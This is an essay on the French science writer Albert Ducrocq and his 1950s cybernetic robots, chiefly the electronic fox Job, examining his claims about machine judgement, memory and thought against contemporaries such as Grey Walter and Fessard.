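# Albert Ducrocq on whether machines can think and on machine consciousness

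## Albert Ducrocq and the arrival of cybernetics in France

Albert Ducrocq (1921–2001) was a French electronics specialist, science writer and broadcaster. In the early 1950s he built a family of small robots that moved about on their own, and he argued from them that a machine could reproduce the elementary workings of a brain. The best known was an electronic fox named Job. The robots came out of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, which the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in 1948. Popular accounts of cybernetics were full of "thinking machines" and "electronic brains", and several French writers objected that nothing in such machines thinks. Ducrocq's side of the argument is worth reading closely because he built what he described, so when he wrote of a reflex, a memory or a judgement, he had a particular motor, contact or switch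 in mind.

Johnson recounts in *‘French’ Cybernetics* (2014) that Wiener wrote *Cybernetics* at the suggestion of Enrique Freymann, director of the Paris publishing house Hermann. When they met in 1947, Freymann proposed a book on control mechanisms in machines and organisms, and Wiener delivered the manuscript three months later. He took the title from the Greek *kubernētēs*, a steersman. The book became a bestseller, which neither man had expected, yet no French translation appeared until 2014. Wiener's second book was available in French from 1952, but French readers of the 1950s depended largely on French authors for the principles of the subject. Ducrocq and his fellow popularisers liked to remind them that the physicist André-Marie Ampère had already used the word *cybernétique* in 1834 for a part of the science of government.

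### From atomic physics to robots

Jung's *Hubert Curien et le Prix Albert Ducrocq* (2012) is the main source for the outline of Ducrocq's life. Jung had belonged to Ducrocq's space club and admired him, so his dates are more useful than his praise. Ducrocq grew up in Versailles and built a radio set as a boy. In 1944 he took a science degree in Paris in physics, mechanics and differential calculus. He then prepared a thesis on atomic physics with the Nobel laureate Louis de Broglie and taught electronic physics at a professional school. He began his journalism in 1948 with articles in *Science pour tous*, and wrote for *Sciences et Avenir* from 1950. His first books were about weapons and interplanetary travel.

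Jung dates Ducrocq's turn to cybernetics to 1949, when he became enthusiastic about the newly invented transistor and its possible uses in engineering. By 1952 he was a consulting engineer and had made Calliope, a machine that composed texts. Barbara, in *La place de la neurophysiologie dans les débuts de l’intelligence artificielle*, describes Calliope as a simulation of imagination and says Ducrocq collaborated on it with the mathematician Louis Couffignal, who designed calculating machines. In 1953 Ducrocq built Job, which made him internationally famous. He showed it to the French president, Vincent Auriol, at the SICOB, the Paris trade fair for office equipment. In 1957 a national federation for automation elected him its president.

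That October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the radio station Europe 1 hired Ducrocq to explain spaceflight to its listeners. Most French people remember him for this work, which lasted much longer than his robot building. In 2001 CNES, the French space agency, mourned him as the commentator on every milestone of the space age.

During those years he belonged to the Cercle d'études cybernétiques, a society for the study of cybernetics. According to the Société informatique de France (2019), de Broglie created it in 1950 at the prompting of a young engineer, Robert Vallée, with Wiener as patron. Johnson gives the year as 1949, as does the title of the historian Ronan Le Roux's chapter on the society, *Le Cercle d’études cybernétiques (1949-1953)* (2018), so the earlier date is safer. The Cercle held fourteen sessions between 1951 and 1953. Its members included the science writer Pierre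 de Latil and the mathematician Georges-Théodule Guilbaud, who also wrote early French introductions to cybernetics. Ducrocq was therefore writing among people who knew the subject well and did not always share his taste for comparing machines with brains.

### The books

Ducrocq published three books on these matters in four years. *Appareils et Cerveaux électroniques* (1952), "electronic devices and brains", appeared in Hachette's popular series Bibliothèque des Merveilles. *L'Ere des robots* (1953), "the age of robots", ran to 287 pages and had the fox on its cover. *Découverte de la cybernétique* (1955), "discovery of cybernetics", set out the principles of the field. *Logique de la vie* followed in 1956, and librarians file it under both cybernetics and the philosophy of biology. Ducrocq still used the word "cybernetics" in the title of *Cybernétique et univers* (1963), the first volume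 of his trilogy on matter, life and mankind.

Some of these texts are easier to consult than others. Enthusiasts have transcribed online, without its title or date, an article in which Ducrocq describes each of his electronic animals in turn. This long first-hand account is the main source for how the machines worked. *Découverte de la cybernétique* is known chiefly through Johnson, who quotes it with page numbers and paraphrases the rest. Little is available on the 1952 book beyond a library record, which lists 177 pages and the subject headings cybernetics, electronics and servomechanism.

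*L'ère des robots* falls in between. The artist Joost Rekveld, in *philidog, miso and more vehicles*, briefly describes it as an odd and very optimistic book, with passages on colour perception as a superfluous luxury, the periodic table as a memory system and the universe as a machine. Towards the end, Ducrocq proposes numbering all notions in binary to create a universal language, then discusses artificial art. A member of Ducrocq's space club reread the book in the week of Ducrocq's death. In a memoir reprinted in the Société astronomique de France's *Centenaire Albert Ducrocq* (2021), he reported finding in it a search for transcendence in the spirit of the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. This is a mourner's impression, given without quotation. Neither reader set out to record Ducrocq's views on thought or consciousness, so a topic missing from their accounts may still appear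 in the book.

### Captain, pilot and helmsman

*Découverte de la cybernétique* explains cybernetics using the chain of command on a ship, shown in a diagram that Johnson reproduces. The captain decides on a destination, which Ducrocq labels the goal. The pilot, who in this old division of labour plots the course but does not steer, works out the sequence of actions that should bring the ship there. Ducrocq calls that sequence the programme, and the helmsman carries it out.

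So far the orders run one way, from captain to pilot to helmsman. But the ship drifts, so the pilot must also observe its actual heading, compare it with the course he planned, and note the difference, the *écart* or deviation. If the course is due east and the ship has drifted a few degrees to the south, he tells the helmsman to correct by that amount, then looks again. Each correction changes the ship's heading, and the pilot uses the new heading to work out the next correction.

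This second circuit is the feedback loop, which returns information about a system's result to the system so that it can correct its own action. Ducrocq draws the loop in dotted lines to distinguish it from the straight chain of orders, and calls it a *boucle d'asservissement*, a loop of servo-control. The French word *asservissement* literally means enslavement. Engineers applied it loosely to any arrangement in which one mechanism follows the commands of another, and Guilbaud explained it that way too, with a master who gives the orders and a slave who does the tiring work. Ducrocq wanted a narrower use, in which real servo-control, "in the cybernetic sense of the term", requires a feedback loop.

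Another of his examples shows what the narrower use excludes. If a candle flame shines on a photoelectric cell connected to amplifiers and relays (switches worked by an electric current), it could set off a hydrogen bomb. A signal with very little energy can thus produce an enormous effect, which was one of the things that fascinated people about electronic control. But no information about the explosion returns to the start of the chain, so the chain would send the same command whatever the result and cannot detect an error, however ingenious its amplifiers. A machine with a feedback loop can reach its goal under conditions that its designer did not foresee in detail, and this ability made engineers and physiologists think they were studying the same thing.

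Ducrocq applied the scheme to the factory of his day. Motors now supplied the force for the machine tools, but the worker still watched the product by eye and corrected the machine by hand when it strayed from the programme. The worker had become part of the loop, in the role of the ship's helmsman. Ducrocq thought this a poor use of a human being. He expected that in the second half of the century people would stop serving as helmsmen, as they had already stopped serving as motors. The automatic pilot of an aircraft, which he counted as genuine servo-control, already showed how. It senses deviations from the set course and corrects them, and its loops have to work together because a deviation about one axis produces another about the next.

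The captain, the pilot and the helmsman are functions, and the diagram does not specify what performs them. Three men can perform them, or one man and two devices. Ducrocq observed that a person in daily life performs all three, often at once.

### Tortoises, and a machine that shunned things

Barbara states that Ducrocq modelled his robots on two machines built in Bristol in 1948 and 1949 by William Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist who specialised in recording the brain's electrical activity. Grey Walter called the slow, shell-covered machines tortoises. According to the University of Bristol's *Grey Walter and his tortoises*, he wanted to show how connections between very few brain cells could produce complex behaviour. Each tortoise had the equivalent of two cells, one sensitive to light and the other to touch. It steered towards a light, and when its shell bumped into something it turned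 aside and found a way round. The tortoises were on show in Paris in 1951, at a conference on calculating machines and human thought.

Electric animals predated Ducrocq's. From 1928, Philips toured Philidog, a dog with photoelectric eyes that rolled towards a lamp and sounded a horn when it came too close. Ducrocq's first machine reacted to the electrical presence of nearby objects rather than to light. It turned away from all of them, including his hand, so he called it Miso, from the Greek for hating. Latil wrote that Ducrocq built it at Versailles in 1952 from Meccano parts. Rekveld dates it to 1950, but Latil's date is more credible because he was a contemporary and a fellow member of the Cercle.

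In his article, Ducrocq compared the sense to a mine detector. He connected a metal plate to the control grid of an oscillating valve, a vacuum tube that did the job of a transistor. When a hand or any other body approached the plate, the current through the valve changed, which triggered a relay. Only a perfect insulator would escape detection. Miso was round and had twelve such plates around its rim, but only the five or six at the front were active as it advanced. When it sensed an obstacle, it stopped, turned on the spot until the way ahead was clear, and set off again without having touched anything. Ducrocq noted with some pleasure that uninitiated spectators found this spectacular. Later versions also had touch contacts to detect the insulating obstacles that the plates missed, and a feeler that kept the machine off steep slopes.

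Ducrocq recognised that none of this went much beyond the tortoises. He was most interested in what he called an organ of decision. When a tortoise hit an obstacle, its steering motor always started in the same direction. Ducrocq gave the later Misos a reversing switch so that they could turn either right or left, depending on the turns they had already made. A metal disc recorded these turns. Each right turn moved the disc one way, each left turn moved it back, and a contact on the disc set the switch for the next obstacle.

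He wired the contact so that the animal "does not like" turning (the quotation marks are his). Suppose it happens to turn right by 50° at the first obstacle. The disc is then displaced to the right, so the animal will turn left at the second. If that turn is 30°, the disc is still 20° to the right, and Miso turns left again at the third obstacle. The online transcription prints 50° and 30° as "500" and "300", evidently through misread degree signs.

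Ducrocq then complicated the rule so that each turn, whatever its size, would move the disc by a fixed extra amount as soon as it began. He called this *prise en charge*, the phrase for the minimum fare on a taxi meter, since a taxi ride is also counted as a fixed charge plus the distance. With a charge of 10°, three right turns of 15°, 20° and 15° count as 25°, 30° and 25°, which makes 80°. A single left turn of 60° counts as 70°. The right-hand total is larger, so Miso goes left. Without the charge, the totals would have been 50° on the right and 60° on the left, and it would have gone right. The charge reverses the decision because it makes several small turns count for more than one large turn of about the same total. Ducrocq called this a "habit", which is an odd word for it because a habit usually makes the next repetition easier, while here every repetition counts against turning the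 same way again.

He also wrote of an embryo of personality, and of a right turn as a bad memory for the animal. The first phrase has some basis. Two identically built Misos facing the same wall will turn different ways if they have turned differently before, and an observer who did not know their histories could not predict which way each would turn. The second phrase overstates what the disc can do. The disc registers how far the machine turned, but not where the obstacle stood or whether the turn got the machine clear of it. A right turn is "bad" only because Ducrocq wired the machine so that every turn counts against turning the same way again.

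The disc does, however, meet the strict test that he set out in 1955. The machine's turns move the disc, and the disc's position steers the next turn to cancel the imbalance. This forms a feedback loop, though a crude one that acts only when something is in the way. The disc keeps only a running balance of the turns, not a list of them, so a right turn of 50° followed by a left turn of 30° leaves it in the same position as the same two turns in the opposite order.

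Ducrocq named his next three machines Barbara, Cesare and Felapton, after the medieval mnemonics for valid syllogisms. Photographs show three-wheeled vehicles with photoelectric eyes, much closer to Grey Walter's design than Miso was. In the fifth machine, Job, the record of past events changed an electrical setting in the circuit that controlled whether the fox walked or explored.

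## Reflex, judgement and memory in the electronic fox Job

The Miso robots had persuaded Ducrocq that a machine with a memory could go beyond reflexes, and he built Job to show it. In the article on his electronic animals, he treated a reflex as an action that a perception triggers automatically. He saw only reflexes in Philidog and in Grey Walter's tortoises. He contrasted reflexes with the cerebral act (*acte cérébral*), a decision that results from present sense impressions and stored memories together. He argued that a machine that made all its decisions this way would be an elementary model of a true artificial brain.

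Physiology supported the distinction. Ducrocq noted that in a human reflex the perception does not reach the brain. In the online transcription, the spinal cord then combines present and past, which contradicts his point, so a line is probably missing. *The science of life*, a popular survey of biology, likewise assigned automatic actions to the spinal cord and the lower parts of the brain, and memory and association to the cerebral hemispheres. A mammal without its hemispheres kept its reflexes but could not learn, understand or remember.

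Ducrocq kept the word "reflex" for fixed responses, but the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, who trained dogs to salivate at a signal, used it more widely. Pavlov (1927), in *Conditioned Reflexes*, called "signal reflexes" the most fundamental physiological characteristic of the cerebral hemispheres. A dog acquires such a reflex through experience, so for Pavlov a reflex could depend on the past and involve the brain.

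### Five senses and one switch

Job was a tricycle weighing 4 kg, with a front wheel that steered and drove it. A neck above this wheel carried the head, which a motor could swing through 180°. When the head reached the end of its travel or bumped into something at the side, the motor reversed and swung it back. Ducrocq called this movement exploration.

At any moment Job either walked or explored, depending on whether a changeover switch sent the battery current to the walking motor or the exploration motor. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, describes a similar arrangement in the tortoises, whose relays switched power to the steering motor or the driving motor according to the current in their coils. The new part of Job was the circuit that worked the switch.

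Touch acted directly on the switch. When something pressed against the head, contacts closed and the fox stopped walking. The moving fox has to stop when it meets an obstacle, whatever it sees or hears, but it can physically either walk or explore in response to a light or a sound. Ducrocq therefore gave touch priority over the other senses, with a completely separate circuit, and he counted it as Job's reflex.

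Job combined sight, hearing and head position. For sight, the fox had two photoelectric cells with blinkers. A single cell responds identically to a lamp and to one four times as strong and twice as far away. Two blinkered cells respond differently to them, and Ducrocq thought this gave the fox some perception of depth. (The transcription puts the stronger lamp at half the distance, which must be a slip, since light weakens with the square of the distance.) For hearing, Job had a simple but sensitive microphone.

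Sight and hearing together controlled the current through one valve, which Ducrocq labelled L. The angle of the head controlled the current through another, L′, through a potentiometer in the neck, the kind of component used in a volume knob. Both currents passed through the coil of the main relay, which operated the changeover switch. The relay responded to the total current, so no single sense determined what the fox did.

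Ducrocq called the fifth sense *flair*, a dog's sense of smell, but it detected nearby objects electrically rather than by odour. It used a metal plate that formed the fox's muzzle and worked like the plates on Miso's rim. *Flair* had its own relay, which could work the changeover switch as touch did. Because this relay also fed the circuit that controlled Job's memory, Ducrocq placed *flair* between the reflex and the combined senses.

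### Judgement at half a milliampere

Ducrocq wrote that combining the impressions of three senses was a complex operation that reproduced judgement. In his example, the main relay closes only when the current reaches 1 milliampere and stays closed until it falls to 0.50 milliampere. The fox walks while the relay is closed and explores while it is open.

Suppose the relay is closed and the fox sees a light that leaves the current at 0.51 milliamperes. The relay stays closed and the fox keeps walking. Ducrocq says that it has "decided" to walk, but only just. If a faint sound then takes the current below 0.50 for a moment, the relay opens and the fox starts to explore. When the sound stops, the current can return to 0.51, but the relay needs 1 milliampere to close, so the fox keeps exploring under the same light and current that had kept it walking before.

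A touch on the head always stops the fox, but the effect of a sound depends on the light and the angle of the head. For example, a sound that lowers the current by 0.03 milliamperes will stop a fox whose current is at 0.51 but have no effect on one at 0.80. Ducrocq called the regions around 0.50 and 1 milliampere the "critical zones" of the fox's behaviour. He adjusted the amplifiers so that situations that were easy to set up would fall within these zones.

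But a judgement, in the usual sense, can be mistaken. A driver may judge that there is room to overtake when there is not. Job's relay cannot make this kind of mistake, because it opens at 0.50 milliamperes by construction and there is no fact about the light or the sound for it to get wrong. The circuit reproduces one part of judging, in which several considerations add up to a single outcome and a small one can decide it.

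The gap between the two thresholds also means that at 0.70 milliamperes the fox continues whatever it was doing, whether walking or exploring. The relay thus already carries a trace of the past, though Ducrocq did not discuss this consequence or count it as memory. After giving the example, he wrote that integrative memory, the most important element of the cerebral act, had yet to appear in the circuit.

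### A surface dented by events

Ducrocq distinguished two kinds of memory. Simple memory, or recording, stores a series of signals on some material and gives them back in the same order, as a phonograph disc or a magnetic wire does. Integrative memory blends events into one lasting state. He asked readers to imagine a surface, flat at first, in which each event makes a small dent. Everything a person has witnessed since birth has marked the surface, and its present shape represents that person's mentality, although the person no longer remembers each event in detail.

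In Job, a motor performed the function of this surface. Ducrocq called it the *caractériel*, or character motor, and wired it in series with the exploration motor, so it could turn whenever the fox explored. As it turned, it moved a potentiometer that set the voltage on an auxiliary grid, an extra control electrode inside the valve L′. A high voltage let current through L′ even when the signal from the neck opposed it, and a low voltage blocked the valve.

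Ducrocq gave no figures for this part of the circuit, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose a lamp lets 0.40 milliamperes through L, and L′ adds 0.15. The total is 0.55, so a walking fox keeps walking. The fox then spends some time exploring for other reasons, and the character motor moves to a position where L′ adds only 0.05. If the fox later walks up to the same lamp with its head at the same angle, the total will be 0.45, and the fox will stop to explore. Ducrocq wrote that the fox would behave differently in an identical situation from one day to the next, because it would have "lived" in the meantime.

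Ducrocq did not want the character motor to run all the time. Three contacts governed a control circuit that could short-circuit it. The motor's own movement worked one contact, so that the motor stopped itself after running for a certain time. The rear wheels worked another, and the *flair* relay worked the third. He said that the fox's character changed while the motor ran and stayed fixed while it was short-circuited, when the fox could have only "variations of mood". These came from the battery, whose voltage also affected L′ and fell as the battery ran down or the motors drew more power.

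The angle of the fox's head determined how much influence its memory had. The character motor could influence the main relay only through L′, which was very sensitive when the head pointed straight ahead and much less so when the head had turned fully to one side. Ducrocq concluded that the fox lived mainly on its memory when it looked ahead and relied mostly on its perceptions when its head was turned. He compared this to human temperament, which he thought ranged from the hedonist to the contemplative according to the weight of the past. He added that this weight also varied with circumstances in any one person.

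The character motor can record much less than the image of the surface suggests. Dents in a surface lie in different places, so different events can leave separate marks, but the motor has a single position. It turns just as far when a lamp makes the fox explore for ten seconds as when a noise does. Counters on a rear wheel also started the motor at intervals, regardless of what the fox sensed. Job's past can therefore only make it more ready or less ready to stop, whatever the stimulus, whereas a person who has forgotten every childhood encounter with dogs may still fear dogs and nothing else.

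### The argument for an artificial brain

Put in order, Ducrocq's reasoning runs as follows:

1. A reflex depends on present perception alone.
2. A cerebral act depends on present perception and on the stored past.
3. Apart from its response to touch, Job acts on present perception and on the stored past.
4. A machine that acts on both is an elementary model of a brain.
5. Job is therefore an elementary model of a brain.

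The circuit bears out what Ducrocq says about Job. The difficulty is that a machine needs very little to perform cerebral acts by these definitions. A thermostat that turns the heating on at 18 degrees and off at 20 performs them. At 19 degrees, the heating may be on or off, depending on whether the room was last too cold or too warm, so the thermostat acts on both the present temperature and a trace of past ones. Job would perform cerebral acts even without its character motor, because of the gap between the relay's thresholds. So would the later Misos, whose discs added up their turns.

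Ducrocq could have replied that he asked for a "complex" result of impressions and memories. Job does combine more than a thermostat does. But if complexity is what matters, a cerebral act differs from simpler behaviour only in degree, and he did not say how much complexity would be enough.

The conclusion is easier to accept if a model of a brain need only share some feature with brains, as a model of blended memory does. Whether such a model explains anything is a separate question. Rettschlag recounts in *Maschinenverhalten. Die kybernetischen Schildkröten von Grey Walter* (2025) that opinions differed at the time on whether such machines could help to form or test theories of behaviour. Grey Walter thought they could teach something about the brain. Rettschlag also observes that once people had working machines to describe, they paid less attention to differences between the meanings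 of their terms. This happened with Ducrocq's "memory", which refers to a person's whole mentality in his image of the surface and to the position of one potentiometer in his fox.

### Whether Job learned

Ducrocq did not say in the article that Job learned or understood anything. But a machine whose behaviour changes because of what has happened to it might seem to learn, and experiments on animals offer two ways to check whether it does.

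The American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes, and they learned to work a latch to get out and reach a bit of fish. For Job to learn in this way, a successful movement would have to change the setting differently from an unsuccessful one. None of the three contacts that govern the character motor distinguishes between the two. One limits the motor's running time and another responds to the wheels. The third, for *flair*, comes closest, but it registers only that something, possibly an obstacle, is near the muzzle. Ducrocq described nothing in the circuit that would record whether the fox then got past the obstacle, or favour the movement that worked.

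Ducrocq's strict test for servo-control, which Johnson quotes from the 1955 book, leads to a similar result. By this later standard, Job's touch circuit, which Ducrocq called a reflex, corrects itself better than its memory, which he called cerebral. The memory does form a circle of influence, because exploring turns the character motor and the motor's position affects when the fox next explores. But unlike the ship in Ducrocq's diagram, the motor's setting has no planned course, so there is no deviation to correct. The touch circuit is closer to the pilot. When an obstacle presses on the head, the head swings away until it is clear and the contact opens.

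Pavlov's dogs learned differently, by association, and Grey Walter already had a circuit that did the same, which he called CORA, for Conditioned Reflex Analogue. According to the Science Museum Group's *Conditioned Reflex Analogue, ‘CORA’, England, 1950-1953*, the engineer W. J. "Bunny" Warren assembled it at the Burden Neurological Institute in Bristol. Boden explains in *Grey Walter’s Anticipatory Tortoises* that CORA repeatedly received two stimuli in quick succession, only the second of which naturally produced a response. Eventually the first produced the response on its own, but the link faded unless the two occurred together again from time to time.

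Grey Walter told a study group on child development about a demonstration in which a tortoise had to get round a stool to reach its "food". He blew a police whistle and kicked the machine, and repeated this about a dozen times. Then he took the stool away and blew the whistle, and the machine swerved as if the stool were still there. He also tried to teach it that one note meant food and another meant an obstacle. When he sounded both, it usually went off into the dark and circled there for minutes. He could cure it by leaving it alone, by switching it off and on again, or by cutting out the learning circuit.

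Job would have failed the whistle test. If someone blew a whistle before each of twenty collisions and then blew it with no obstacle present, the whistle might stop the fox more easily or less easily than before, because the character motor may well have moved during the collisions. But the same change would also affect the fox's response to a lamp that had nothing to do with the collisions. Like Job, CORA did not register success, but it stored which signal came before which event.

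The most favourable comparison for Job is with simpler changes that psychologists also count as learning. In habituation, an animal gradually stops responding to a repeated stimulus, while in sensitisation a stimulus makes it respond more strongly afterwards, often to other stimuli as well. Neither requires the animal to link two events. Job's general change of readiness looks a little like sensitisation, although Ducrocq reported no experiment measuring how the fox's responses changed. If this is learning, it is very limited, and it gives no reason to speak of understanding, because nothing in the circuit represents a wall or a lamp, or what is likely to follow from meeting one.

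CORA also complicates the remark that the tortoises had only reflexes. The remark is fair to the original machines, since Holland attributes the learning, memory and association on Grey Walter's list of animal-like qualities to CORA, not to the two-celled tortoise alone. But in January 1951 the journalist Chapman Pincher reported from the Paris conference that a moving tortoise responded to a whistle alone after twenty pairings with a flash of light. That August, Grey Walter published an article about a tortoise that learned, *A Machine that Learns*, in *Scientific American*. Boden writes that CORA worked only as a box on the bench, though Grey Walter did connect it to a tortoise's circuits. Ducrocq built Job two years after these reports, and his article does not mention CORA.

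### Quotation marks and a scale model

Ducrocq put quotation marks around "decided" and "lived", and around the "reflection" during which the fox used least power, but not around "judgement", "memory", "perception" or "brain". On the whole, he marked the words that described the fox as if it had an inner life and left unmarked the nouns that he had tied to a part of the circuit. He did not do this consistently, since he also wrote without quotation marks that the fox lives on its memory and that it sees the world with a fresh mind at the end of each swing of the head.

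He also admitted that Job was only an elementary "scale model" of the brain's work, in judgement as well as in perception. He wrote that two photoelectric cells were very poor accessories compared with a retina, and that future electronic animals would make his own tinkering look disconcertingly poor. These admissions concern the number and quality of the parts. He did not suggest in the article that a brain might need a different kind of memory from Job's, or that more circuits of the same sort might fail to produce judgement in the full sense.

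## The brain as a circuit and the boundary with mind

Ducrocq compared his fox, Job, with a brain. In the article on his electronic animals, he also described the brain itself as a machine, and he gave Job a feature that he believed he had found in the brain.

### Interrupted perception

Ducrocq wrote that the human brain works as a closed machine most of the time. In his account, it takes in information only during short intervals, 10 to 12 times a second, and adjusts its work to what it has just gathered. He cited the cinema as evidence, because people see separate images at a few per second but a film above about a dozen. He thought hearing followed a similar law, since noises in quick enough succession become a continuous sound. He attributed both effects to the brain rather than to the eye or the ear.

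In Job's version, counters on a rear wheel operated two contacts. The first closed after three turns of the wheel and set a relay, which held until something affected the movement of the head. The second closed after six turns. With both contacts closed, the circuit cut off the fox's perceptions and started the exploration motor and the character motor, whose position served as Job's memory. The head then swung until it hit something at the side or reached the end of its travel, either of which restored the perceptions.

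This resembles Ducrocq's brain less than he suggested. He thought the brain opened to the world at regular times, but Job's perception shut off after the fox had travelled a certain distance, so it would never shut off if the fox stood still. The brain he described was closed except for brief openings, while Job's senses worked for six turns of the wheel and shut off for part of one swing of the head. That brain also changed its work in response to what it had just perceived, but Job's character motor ran during the shutoff, so the fox's memory changed while it perceived almost nothing.

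Ducrocq gave no source for the figure of 10 to 12. It falls within the range of the alpha rhythm, an electrical wave of roughly 8 to 13 cycles a second that the German psychiatrist Hans Berger discovered in recordings from the human scalp. Physiologists were still arguing about where such waves came from. Barbara, in *Alfred Fessard*, describes a three-way debate between specialists in nerve fibres, researchers who favoured slow potentials in the neurons' branches, and others who favoured synchronised activity at the junctions between neurons. Attempts to derive the waves from the activity of single cells had failed. Because the rhythm's origin was in doubt, Ducrocq had little ground for stating as fact that the brain took in the world at that rate.

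A brain that took in information continuously but responded slowly would still fuse the images of a film, so the cinema does not settle the question either. Similarly, if a slow electric meter receives a dozen pulses a second, its needle stands almost still because it responds too slowly to follow them, even though the meter is never disconnected.

### Fessard on nervous circuits

Alfred Fessard (1900–1982) did more than anyone to rebuild French neurophysiology after the war. Barbara records no comment by him on Ducrocq or on the figure of 10 to 12, but his general objections to cybernetic models apply to Job. He nevertheless thought cybernetics could give physiologists new explanations to test and a language for complex circuits, and he invited Wiener and the American neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch to Paris.

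At the 1951 Paris conference on calculating machines and human thought, Fessard warned that different mechanisms can produce the same final result. Similar performance is therefore weak evidence of similar mechanisms. Job and a person may both react differently to the same lamp on two days because of what happened in between. It does not follow that anything in the person resembles a motor turning a potentiometer.

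Fessard preferred to compare machines and brains at the scale of the single neuron, and he found the usual circuit diagrams too rigid at that scale. Neurons also affect one another at a distance and through leakage currents, which the diagrams don't show, and chance plays a part in what they do together. In a lecture at the Sorbonne in 1953, the year of Job, he added that cybernetic systems were too fragile, because removing a single neuron would generally spoil the properties of the whole. Job has this weakness because its blended memory reaches the main relay only through the valve L′. If that valve fails, the memory no longer affects what the fox does. People lose neurons throughout their lives without such drastic effects.

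Ducrocq's collaborator Couffignal had already looked for parallels between calculating machines and the brain in the early 1940s. He and the physiologist Louis Lapicque studied the cerebellum, a part of the brain whose rows of folds look a little like the repeated units of such a machine. They gave up the comparison after deciding, according to Barbara, that superficial similarities in structure were of no interest and that they had no sound theory for comparing function.

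Others at the conference were bolder than Fessard. Grey Walter replied to him that engineers had so far always managed to build an electronic analogue of any property of the nervous system, simple or complex. McCulloch and his colleagues held that the brain is a calculating machine of a kind that people had not yet built. Ducrocq's hopes for the successors of Job put him closer to Walter and McCulloch than to Fessard.

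### Two photocells and ten billion neurons

Ducrocq admitted that Job was a poor model. He compared the fox's two photoelectric cells with the 140 million cells in the human retina, and he put the number of neurons in the brain at about 10 billion. (Recent estimates are closer to 86 billion.) He expected electronics to close the gap, because manufacturers could already make vacuum tubes the size of a pea and transistors would soon be no bigger than a phonograph needle. He hoped that engineers would build electronic brains the size of a human one, and he predicted miracles in electronic animals.

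His own figures do not support his conclusion. A steel phonograph needle takes up roughly 25 cubic millimetres, so a space the size of a human brain, about 1.4 litres, would hold about 56,000 of them, leaving no room for wiring. Ten billion would fill 250 cubic metres, the volume of a fair-sized flat. Miniaturisation later went much further than he foresaw, and a single chip can now carry well over ten billion transistors.

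The number of parts was only one difficulty, though. Job's two cells act together on a single valve, whose current rises or falls. If Ducrocq had wired 140 million cells into that valve in the same way, the fox still could not have told a square from a circle of the same brightness, because the circuit would have added up the light without recording where it fell. To see a shape, a machine has to compare what different cells receive.

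Ducrocq could have answered that engineers can supply the right arrangement as well as the right number. That is a fair answer, and it would keep the difference between Job and a brain one of degree, at least in performance. Louis de Broglie, with whom Ducrocq had prepared his thesis, was less sure. In his address to the 1951 conference, which Barbara quotes, de Broglie accepted that there were extensive analogies between machines and the nervous system. But he did not see how even a very advanced machine could have the human brain's faculties of initiative and creation, from which science itself comes. Ducrocq had something to offer on both faculties, since he had built a machine that wrote poems and had a theory of who gives the orders.

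### Calliope and the imagination cell

In the article, Ducrocq mentioned that he had wanted to put an "imagination cell" into Job, and that the fox spoke a binary language using a green and a red lamp on its head. He said he would not discuss the question there. He described no circuit for the cell and did not say whether it worked, so his mention of it is not evidence that the fox could think.

Calliope produced texts, but how it did so is unclear. Diccan's *Arts of the text*, part of an online survey of digital art, describes it as a "binary generator" of poetry. Diccan's *History Industrial* places Ducrocq directly after Victor Hugo's séances in Jersey, at which a table leg spelled out messages by knocking a certain number of times for each letter. Both descriptions suggest that Calliope turned a code of simple signals into words, but neither explains its circuit.

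Couffignal later gave a fuller account of a robot poet, which may not have been Calliope, at a 1965 meeting in Geneva. Waliya (2023) quotes this account in *Twittérature*. People put a vocabulary and the rules of grammar into the machine so that its sentences would be correct, but left the choice of words and ideas entirely to the machine. Couffignal presented one of its poems alongside one by the surrealist Paul Éluard, and several of his listeners thought the robot's was more poetic.

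Such a machine can be very simple. It could fill in a sentence of the form "the [adjective] [noun] [verb]" from lists of eight adjectives, eight nouns and eight verbs. Three random on-off signals pick one word out of eight, so nine signals are enough to produce any of the 512 possible sentences. A few of them will probably be striking, but the machine has no way to rank them and could not throw out a dull one. Saying that it chooses an idea credits it with something that happens in the reader. If imagination consists of producing unexpected combinations and then recognising the good ones, a machine of this kind does only the first. The comparison with Éluard does not change this, because the audience was judging two poems that somebody had already picked.

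The description of Calliope as a simulation of imagination comes from Barbara, a historian. Ducrocq did not mention the machine in the article on his animals. The robot poet was well enough known by 1953 that the novelist Boris Vian wrote an article about it.

Calliope was not the first machine to generate poems or other text automatically, although *Arts of the text* calls it the first automatic poem generator and Diccan's *L'art Génératif. Complements to the book text* calls it the first automatic text generator. John Clark, an English grocer and printing worker, began building a machine for composing Latin verse in 1830 and finished it in the 1840s. For a shilling, visitors to the Egyptian Hall in London could watch it make a new hexameter in about a minute. Every line had the same grammatical pattern, so any combination of words would scan.

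It is not certain whether Calliope came before another electronic text generator, Christopher Strachey's program for composing love letters on the Manchester computer. Strachey's program is usually dated to 1952, although one historian prefers 1953. Jung writes that Calliope existed by 1952, while Diccan gives 1953. Huglo, in *Essai sur la poésie numérique de Jacques Donguy*, lists Calliope and Strachey's program among the forerunners of digital poetry, along with a poem whose interchangeable words allow 6,227,020,800 versions, the number of ways to order thirteen items. A poet can write a poem of this kind with pen and paper.

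### Who gives the orders

In *Découverte de la cybernétique*, Ducrocq wrote that machines had entered the control circuit at the level of servo-control and would now move up it until they held "tous les postes", every post in the ship diagram. These include the post of the captain, who sets the goal. Ducrocq's sentence comes from a history of factory machinery and does not single out the captain, but Johnson infers from it that machines can reproduce the captain's function as well as the pilot's and the helmsman's.

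Ducrocq's definition of life supports the same conclusion. Following Wiener, he defined life as organisation that resists entropy, the general drift towards disorder, and he called life the natural realisation of cybernetics. On this view, a human captain is a cybernetic system made by nature, and nothing in the definition rules out an artificial system doing the same job.

At the end of the article on his animals, however, Ducrocq kept human beings in command. He foresaw people relying more and more on calculating machines and electronic brains for intellectual work. (In 1955 he predicted that the number of computers in use worldwide would double every two years.) He thought the earth would inevitably fill with mobile robots as well. He called them a people of slaves, of the most varied races, who would carry out whatever material tasks human beings chose to give them.

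The two passages are compatible if goals come in layers. Suppose someone orders a robot to keep a warehouse stocked with timber. The robot works out that it must make a trip to the sawmill today, plans the route and steers. It is the captain of that trip, but the person whose order led to it is now more like a shipowner, a role missing from Ducrocq's diagram. His fellow populariser Latil took roughly this line. According to Johnson, he argued that at each stage of automation people delegate the programme to the machine and set the limits within which it works. Ducrocq may have taken this for granted, but he did not write it in either passage.

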